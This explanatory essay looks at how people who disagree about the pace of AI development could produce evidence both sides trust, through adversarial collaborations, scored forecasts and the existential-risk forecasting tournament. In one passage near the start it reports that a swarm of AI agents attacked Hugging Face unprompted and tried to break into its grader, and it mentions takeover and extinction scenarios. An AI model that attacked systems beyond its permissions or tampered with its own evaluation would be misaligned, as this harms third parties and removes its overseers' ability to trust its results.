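# How people who disagree about the pace of AI development can build evidence and institutions that both sides trust

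## The dispute over pace and what would make evidence trusted by both sides

The pace of AI development is the speed at which companies increase the capabilities of their most advanced AI systems. Public arguments often confuse this with how quickly people adopt existing systems. Pace became a public question in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that other researchers who also worried about AI attacked the letter because they thought it drew attention to speculative risks and away from harms the industry was already causing.

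By the end of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for slower progress, the American president opposed a slowdown, and members of Congress had a bill to ban the most powerful systems. All of them can cite evidence, but much of it does not persuade their opponents. Researchers in several fields have developed procedures for such disputes, including studies that opponents design together, scored forecasts, bets, prediction markets, judged debates, and inspections by outsiders. Whether any of these can help depends on what the two sides disagree about.

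### The positions in late 2026

The current round of the dispute began with a call to "pace the frontier", the frontier being the most capable AI systems at any given time. Employees of the leading companies used the phrase for an open letter in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted it in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but behaved no better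 could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

He had seen little value in the 2023 letter because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, so nobody would have known how to use the extra months. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would let safety research catch up. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, replied the same day, saying he agreed (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Altman has since added that progress will still be rapid under pacing, but "slower than it otherwise could be".

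Others oppose a slowdown. Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both disagreed with the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes coordination in particular, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He argued that the industry did not need a joint slowdown because Meta had held back a model of its own accord, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The wider case for speed is that the benefits would come sooner and that rivals would not wait. Amodei grants both points, writing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave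 the technology to authoritarian powers.

Other researchers doubt the premise. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and favors making society resilient over restraining development. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, these models will never reach human-level intelligence, even without limits on the pace of their development.

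Others want to stop, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reason: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

Some positions shifted in the autumn, mostly among people who already favoured slowing down. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a law to limit recursive self-improvement. As Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg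 Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Casar replied that laws are better than blog posts. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, so the argument is about to move to legislation.

### Four disputes in one

People who argue about the pace of AI development are usually arguing about four questions at once: what AI will be able to do and when, how dangerous that would be, whether a slowdown would work, and what risks are worth taking for what benefits. Someone can agree with Amodei on two of these and with Trump on the other two.

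LeCun and Amodei disagree in their forecasts of AI capability. On danger, Bristow and colleagues found that two communities of AI researchers have a root disagreement over how likely an uncontrollable AI system is. They trace several later disputes to it, including whether the other side is arguing in good faith. To someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is nearly impossible, a chief executive who warns of it looks like he has a commercial motive. So the distrust partly follows from the disagreement, and civility alone will not remove it.

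Whether a slowdown would work depends on how others behave. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step Anthropic promised in September to take alone was to let outside evaluators watch it from within. Slowing down depended on competitors, an antitrust waiver from the US government, and talks with authoritarian states. The delay Anthropic announced in November does not depend on anyone else, but it is partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues inside the company and will make up some of the lost time.

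A finding from November shows why evidence can settle a dispute about capability long before it settles one about acceptable risk. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its main result, according to The Indian Express, was that the models' scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Within months, Greenblatt could compare his forecast with a measured rate and see that it had been too low.

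Suppose everybody accepts the 1.9. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and fears catastrophe, concludes that time is running out. A person with an incurable illness might conclude that the cure will come sooner. Amodei understands that second reaction personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Both readers have the number right. To agree about pace, they would have to agree on how many months of delayed cures a given drop in the chance of catastrophe is worth. Better data can make the estimates of delay and risk more precise, but no measurement will settle how much of one to accept for less of the other.

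Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, suggest that the public argument depends less on values than one might expect. They used language models to break down guests' statements about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, into conclusions and the premises behind them. Each premise was classified as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including 9,182 pairs on human extinction, and looked for where the two could not both be true. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

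On extinction, causal claims made up 40.1% of the root differences and forecasts 25.7%. Values made up 11.1%, less than the 16.6% expected from their share of the premises. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half. On AI companionship, the speakers also disagreed about what a good human connection is and whether an artificial one counts, but that debate was small and the higher-than-expected share of value differences was not statistically significant. An earlier project, in which experts with opposed views on AI risk spent months in structured discussion, also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts.

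This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to settle disagreements with evidence, but three limitations weaken it somewhat. The speakers were all guests on one podcast. Language models did the sorting, and two human reviewers checked the extracted arguments but not how the disagreements were later classified. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unspoken, so the models had to infer them.

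A more basic difficulty is that the dispute over pace probably involves values as well as facts. Nobody on the podcast is in favour of extinction, so an argument about whether it will happen leaves little room for a clash of values. An argument about pace is about policy, and it probably looks more like another pair that Koçak and colleagues compared, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they have four root differences. Evidence would help only with the two causal ones, which are whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will adjust without help. The other two are about values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms.

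### Why the existing evidence persuades so few

Even on the questions that evidence could settle, the evidence available has three defects.

What the public knows about AI and its risks has come primarily from the companies that sell it, as the Associated Press noted in its story on METR's findings, which ran as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR tried to improve on this with its review, but only partly succeeded. According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The public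 therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts it.

Some people will not trust outside auditors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the whole field of AI safety as an extension of Amodei and his associates, and says the auditors he proposes have been funded by Anthropic or are tied to it by marriage. The column also notes that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Whether or not the charge is fair, it spreads because readers who cannot inspect the data have little to go on except the auditors' connections, so they end up arguing about those instead of the numbers.

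Each side also picks its own measures, and a person could honestly use the available ones to defend either "no change" or "twice as fast". The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch AI built by combining many test scores. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Its overall judgement was about 2, with anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, which METR considered very weak evidence. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who looks only at released models can argue that the underlying rate has hardly changed apart from one jump. He also mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI has offered another measure, based on how well its base models predict text.

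The remaining problem is that people often settle on the question after they have seen the result. Greenblatt had put a range on record, so a reader can tell how far off he was from METR's finding. Mowshowitz wrote that the finding did not surprise him, which may be true, but that statement gives no range to check. Thresholds have the same problem. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version of the same report, the company acknowledged that it might plausibly have passed that factor, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. That figure is below 2 but also roughly 2, and nobody had agreed beforehand which description would count.

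### From a claim to a scored question

To avoid this sort of confusion, forecasters use the term *crux* for a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger matter. Amodei states one in his second essay, where he says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Koçak and colleagues found a likely crux in the disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The two differ over whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other differences follow from that one.

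Nobody could rule on this claim as it stands, because "gradually enough" has no agreed meaning. *Operationalisation* means turning such a claim into a question that a third party can answer with yes, no or a number. One attempt might be "Will Epoch AI's index rise at least 1.5 times as fast in 2027 as it did on average in 2025 and 2026, according to the figures Epoch publishes by 31 January 2028?" This specifies a measure, a period, a source and a threshold. But an index of test scores is weak evidence of whether safety measures are keeping up, and the losing side may object that test scores were never the point. Both sides therefore have to accept the wording before the answer is known. They also need someone to make the *resolution*, the ruling on the answer, and that person has to know in advance how to treat a result of 1.49.

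Forecasters give probabilities, and a single outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong. Over many forecasts, though, one can check *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about seven in ten occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new, by quoting the long-run average every time.

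The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for being confident when they are right. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives the index question a 90% chance of yes and Ben gives it 60%. If the answer is yes, Ana scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Ben scores 0.16. If it is no, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.36. Now suppose Ana privately believed 70% but said 90% to sound the alarm. Based on her real belief, she should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 if she had said 70%. On average, she would expect a worse score from overstating or understating the probability she believes.

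The score is much less useful for rare disasters. If one person gives a catastrophe this decade a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, which both look excellent. Yet that tenfold gap could decide whether a person wants to speed up AI development or stop it. Forecasters can get around this problem only by finding earlier and more frequent events that the two people also disagree about.

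### Five tests for any procedure

The defects above suggest what to ask of an institution that claims to produce evidence for both sides.

1. Was the question agreed in advance? The wording, the measure and the threshold should all be on record before anybody knows the result, and the people who stand to lose should have signed up to them.
2. Is the judge independent of both sides? Money is the obvious tie, but shared employers, friendships and convictions matter too. Even the podcast study has a small problem here, since two of the three models that did its sorting came from Anthropic and OpenAI.
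3. Does error cost anything? The cost may be cash, a worse score or public embarrassment. A pundit who can be wrong for free has no reason to say 70% when 90% gets more attention.
4. Are the data open? Outsiders should be able to redo the sum. On AI this has a real price, because the evidence about what speeds up research might speed up more of it, and an institution may have to settle for letting a few people whom both sides have chosen see everything.
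5. Did anyone change their mind? To know, one needs a record of what people believed before and after. A procedure can pass the other four tests and fail this one, because the question was nobody's crux. It can also go the other way. METR's assessment of Anthropic does badly on openness, yet Mowshowitz reports that it moved many readers towards expecting faster progress. How many of them had been against a slowdown is harder to say, and those are the readers who matter most for this test.

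## Adversarial collaboration in psychology and neuroscience

Scientists who disagree usually publish critiques and replies, and each side runs the experiments that suit its own case. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents agree beforehand which results would support which side, then run the experiments together. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did something similar in 1988 in a dispute about goal setting, with Edwin Locke as co-author. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman introduced the name and a written set of rules in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They thought they had invented the method until Locke told them otherwise, and they credited the earlier work in an *Erratum* (2001).

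### A protocol for working with an opponent

Their dispute was about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and bright, and who cared about social justice as a student. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

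Kahneman and Tversky had found the same error when they asked different groups how many women like Linda fit each description. Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" might explain that result. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either friends or colleagues. A person who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way makes no mistake by giving it the higher number.

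The protocol has eight steps, some of which the three researchers added after their own mishaps. It starts when a scientist who is tempted to write a critique proposes joint research instead. If the two sides differ widely in theory or laboratory routine, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter. The arbiter coordinates the work, rules on disagreements and collects the data. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter for Hertwig and Kahneman.

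The opponents then design a first study, which should include a repeat of any experiment whose unpublished data they dispute. Each looks for results that would change his mind at least a little, and says in advance how he would interpret a result that went against him. The arbiter records all of this so that nobody can argue later about who predicted what. Hertwig, for example, proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought few people would read as either-or, and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would persist.

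In the fourth step, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose one more study to fix the design flaws that people quickly see when they dislike a result.

The remaining rules make it hard for a disappointed participant to suppress the result. The opponents agree at the outset to publish one article under all their names. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter holds them to a length fixed in advance. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one opponent if the other stops cooperating. Everybody works to deadlines, because delay causes conflict. The arbiter has the tie-breaking vote on where to publish, and the journal's editor is warned that the participants may find major revisions impossible.

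In the first experiment, each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description and how many were high school teachers, a "filler" category. Hertwig removed the filler in his extra experiment, while Kahneman used five fillers in his and had students rank the categories first.

| Average estimate out of 100 | First experiment | Hertwig's experiment | Kahneman's experiment |
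|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined description with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined description with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With the wording "and are", the error appeared in the first experiment and in Kahneman's, but not in Hertwig's. Nobody had expected the two wordings to give the same result with fillers and different results without them. Kahneman and Hertwig had also both predicted that "bank tellers who are feminists" would prevent the error, but it did not in the first experiment.

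Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by resemblance, but they wrote that they still disagreed. They thought a collaboration could succeed without agreement if it produced surprising results and new hypotheses to test. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), who were not part of the collaboration, later repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error again for Linda and found no support for the ambiguity explanation. They found no error for a second invented character, James, so FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

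### Income and happiness

Kahneman later used the method in a dispute about income and happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income but stops rising at about $75,000 a year, based on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well past $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment.

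When Killingsworth and Kahneman began work with Mellers on *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), each accepted that the other's results were valid. They agreed that Killingsworth's sliding scale was more sensitive than Gallup's yes-or-no questions, and that Kahneman's plateau was robust enough to appear somewhere in Killingsworth's data. They suspected it would appear among unhappy people. Before looking, they fixed the income at which it should appear. The 2010 threshold was about $97,000 after adjusting for inflation, so they compared incomes below and above $100,000.

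They used quantile regression, which follows a chosen percentile instead of the average that an ordinary regression follows. The 15th percentile, for example, is the person happier than 15% of people with the same income. They measured how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income, a scale on which every doubling of income counts the same. At the 15th percentile, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which was not statistically different from zero. At the 30th percentile, it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below, which neither man had expected. The flattening at the bottom and the acceleration at the top partly cancelled out, which helped produce the straight line Killingsworth had found.

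They could also explain how each had gone wrong. High earners' answers to Gallup's questions about happiness, enjoyment and smiling averaged 89% of a perfect score, so the questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. The questions in effect measured unhappiness, much as a memory test that nearly every healthy person passes measures dementia. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, so he missed that the spread of happiness changes as incomes rise. All of these effects are small. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and $250,000.

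The explanation left both original findings mostly intact, so neither man had lost, which may have made it too easy to accept. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, called the new account "conciliatory, but only thinly linked to the presented statistical evidence". He pointed out that Killingsworth and Kahneman had taken the threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a bent line did not fit clearly better than a straight one. If happiness flattened anywhere, it was above $200,000, where the sample included few people.

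Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, objected to the claim that the suffering of unhappy people diminishes as their income rises to $100,000. This is a causal claim, and they considered its assumptions inappropriate. Killingsworth and Kahneman had written that they were only describing associations, although some of their sentences suggest causation.

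So the collaboration ended the quarrel between the two men, but it may not have found the right answer. It also departed from the 2001 protocol, because Killingsworth analysed the data himself. But he posted a version of the data that others could use, which let Arslan check the result. Deaton took no part, and a note on the first page warns readers not to assume he agrees.

### Two theories of consciousness

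The Cogitate consortium took on a much harder dispute, between two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and the theory's proponents place this network mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, does much of the broadcasting.

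Before publishing any results, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published their plan for testing global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Leading proponents of both theories were co-authors, including Stanislas Dehaene for workspace theory and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for integrated information theory. The two camps and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as a failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data without the proponents.

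*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 people saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy.

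One prediction was about where the brain holds what a person sees. With signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy. With signals from the prefrontal cortex, its accuracy was about 70%. Workspace proponents had correctly predicted that prefrontal signals would be enough to tell the two apart. Proponents of integrated information had correctly predicted that the back of the brain would give the best accuracy and that adding prefrontal signals would not improve it. The computer could also tell which way a face was turned from signals at the back of the brain, but mostly not from prefrontal signals. The participants had plainly seen which way the faces were turned, so workspace theorists have to explain why the prefrontal cortex seemed to carry so little of that information.

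Proponents of integrated information also expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as a picture stayed on the screen. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, which, together with a further test of what that activity represented, was enough for the prediction to pass. Workspace proponents expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes picked up the first burst, but none picked up both. The same analysis found pairs of bursts in visual areas, so it could detect them.

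The last prediction was about connections between brain regions, and neither camp's prediction held on the agreed measure. This was the most serious failure for integrated information theory, because its proponents hold that lasting connections at the back of the brain are part of what makes an experience. An exploratory measure looked better for the workspace theory, but only 12 electrodes were in the visual areas relevant to the rival prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

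The consortium declined to name a winner. Its members published their own reading, each camp added a response, and readers had to weigh the evidence. Workspace proponents have since published another interpretation of the same data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper on how researchers measure consciousness. But the two camps are still working together. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a further test in non-human primates and mice, and their co-authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes some of the original recordings, which outsiders can now examine.

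Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen why a failed prediction might not end the argument. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a separate proposal about which parts of the brain implement it. The core is difficult to test directly, so the consortium tested the proposals. A theorist whose proposal fails can keep the core and propose a different part of the brain, so the predictions were not quite cruxes. The researchers also had no agreed formula for combining a pass on one prediction with a failure on another, and they now say the field urgently needs one.

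### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

Since the 1950s, political psychologists have argued about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people. Some think they do, others think every political group is about equally rigid, and others think extremists on both sides are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

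The team first had to agree on what rigidity was. They listed 44 ways of measuring it and eliminated every one that any member considered flawed, politically slanted or not really about rigidity. The only one left was how far people revise a belief when they see evidence. The team then tested statements and sources on 2,012 people, looking for sources that people on the left and the right trusted about equally and for matched pairs of claims, such as one that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and one that state economies do better under Republican governors.

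In the two main studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of such claims from 0 to 100, read a short piece of evidence in favour and rated them again. A moderator who had not led research supporting any of the three views carried out the main analyses, which the team had registered in advance. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. Extremists also moved slightly less than moderates. People's attitudes to particular political issues, as opposed to the political labels they gave themselves, had no reliable relation to rigidity.

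The researchers agreed on the size and direction of these effects but not on whether they mattered. They wrote that believers in right-wing rigidity and believers in symmetry might each see reasonably strong support for their own view. The disagreement remained partly because the researchers had decided not to set in advance the smallest difference that would count, since any cut-off seemed arbitrary and earlier research offered no clear one. The speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic raised the same problem. If the researchers had agreed that a gap of less than five points was too small to matter, the believers in right-wing rigidity would have lost, but they might also have refused to take part.

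Still, the study narrowed the disagreement. All the researchers now accept that the overall differences are very small, and they recommend asking when and where politics makes people rigid instead of which side is more rigid. They suspect that joint studies will usually produce modest results like this one, because neither side can choose the methods that favor its theory. Journals and universities tend to reward bigger claims, which may be one reason few researchers volunteer for joint studies.

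The study also gives some reason to hope that evidence can change minds about politics. On every topic, more than half of the participants moved towards the evidence, while between 11% and 25% moved away from it. But some may have been trying to please the researchers, and nobody checked whether the new beliefs lasted. The team also did not compare sources that both sides trusted with sources that only one side trusted, so the study cannot show how much trust contributed.

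### Language models as assistants

Opponents have to work out what they disagree about before they can test anything. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used large language models for part of this work. Two camps had been arguing about why people overestimate the percentage of faces in a display that belong to a minority, including whether the overestimate grows when that group is also a minority where the viewer lives.

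The models extracted and organised the competing claims, which helped the team identify the central disagreements. They also drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered studies. These varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority, and did so more when it was also the minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

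How much the models contributed to that is hard to judge because the team did not run a comparable collaboration without them. The researchers also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process feel fairer. This may work less well in an argument about AI, where one side may distrust the companies that build the models.

### How often participants change their minds

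Nobody appears to have counted how often participants in adversarial collaborations change their minds. The evidence is mostly participants' own accounts, in which they mostly report narrowing a claim. Hertwig and Kahneman each gave up part of their claim. Kahneman and Killingsworth went further and explained their own mistakes. Bowes and colleagues made only the weak commitment that researchers, "including us", may need to update their beliefs. The minority-salience study is more useful here because it includes data on how confident the two camps were in specific hypotheses. Published cases may also make the method look better than it is, since a collaboration that collapses early probably doesn't produce a paper.

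With so few cases, any explanation of why some disputes get resolved is tentative. Narrow questions seem to help. Kahneman and Killingsworth disagreed about the shape of one curve, and each could admit an error without giving up a theory of how the mind works. They had also accepted each other's data before they began. The consciousness researchers were defending broad theories, and the experiments did not test the parts they cared about most. Their project had neutral researchers and detailed written predictions but still left the main dispute open, so those safeguards are evidently not enough.

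All of these researchers could run an experiment or reanalyze data they already had. People who disagree about what AI will do in ten years can do neither, so the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk had to rely on forecasts.

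## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the forecasting panels that followed

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people for predicting events no more than a year or two away. This makes them a poor fit for questions about human extinction, and nobody could be rewarded for predicting extinction correctly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that forecasters in this field wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and that it is hard to find nearer events that indicate how the distant ones will go.

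From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Ezra Karger directs research, tried to get around these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The institute recruited *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. If the two groups came to agree on a forecast after months of argument, outsiders would have had a good reason to trust it.

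### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks and 9 in climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. After a fourth stage, forecasting closed on 31 October. The tournament had 59 questions, and each team summarised its members'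 main arguments in writing.

The institute paid for accurate forecasts where it could check them, and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, as Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction this century, but predicts that the typical expert will say 3% and the typical superforecaster 0.5%. Her score depends on the 3% and the 0.5%. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether their forecasts about 2100 are more accurate too.

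### Four months of argument

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For the two AI questions, the experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
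| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups' forecasts were closest on nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

In the team discussions, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically and that an AI would have little reason to spend the effort hunting down people in remote places. The worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI control of critical systems. Some thought people would see the danger and refuse, while others thought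 the efficiency gains would be too large to turn down.

The two groups agreed more on what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the different threats, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first on only one question, how to spend $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing so far, and only in the survey after the tournament. People can therefore disagree eightfold about the chance of extinction and still agree that someone should do more to prevent it, though agreeing to slow an industry down is harder.

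*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that so few participants changed their minds because people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to embarrass them. In support, the study found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people would be.

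The pattern in the forecasts also has a more charitable explanation. Someone who sincerely expects AI to stay manageable until it suddenly starts improving itself would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. That would not explain why the worried participants misjudged everyone else, so both explanations are probably partly right.

Participants had more mundane complaints. The experts and superforecasters had been working on the tournament for months before they met, and posting in the forum was optional. One participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Another had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on such a complicated topic and wanted to set up calls. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

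Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, would rather have concentrated on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In his account, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says the organisers instead asked him to focus on at least 15 questions and encouraged him to look at more. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality, and he suspected that person had other doubts that they never discussed. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up with 22 participants did concentrate on cruxes.

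McCluskey also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A sceptic could reasonably say that the tournament compared superforecasters with people who had chosen to work on existential risk because they already thought it was high.

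The wording of the questions may also affect the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the participants, who had thought about these probabilities before, but nobody had tested that. If using odds lowered their estimates even tenfold, the change would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

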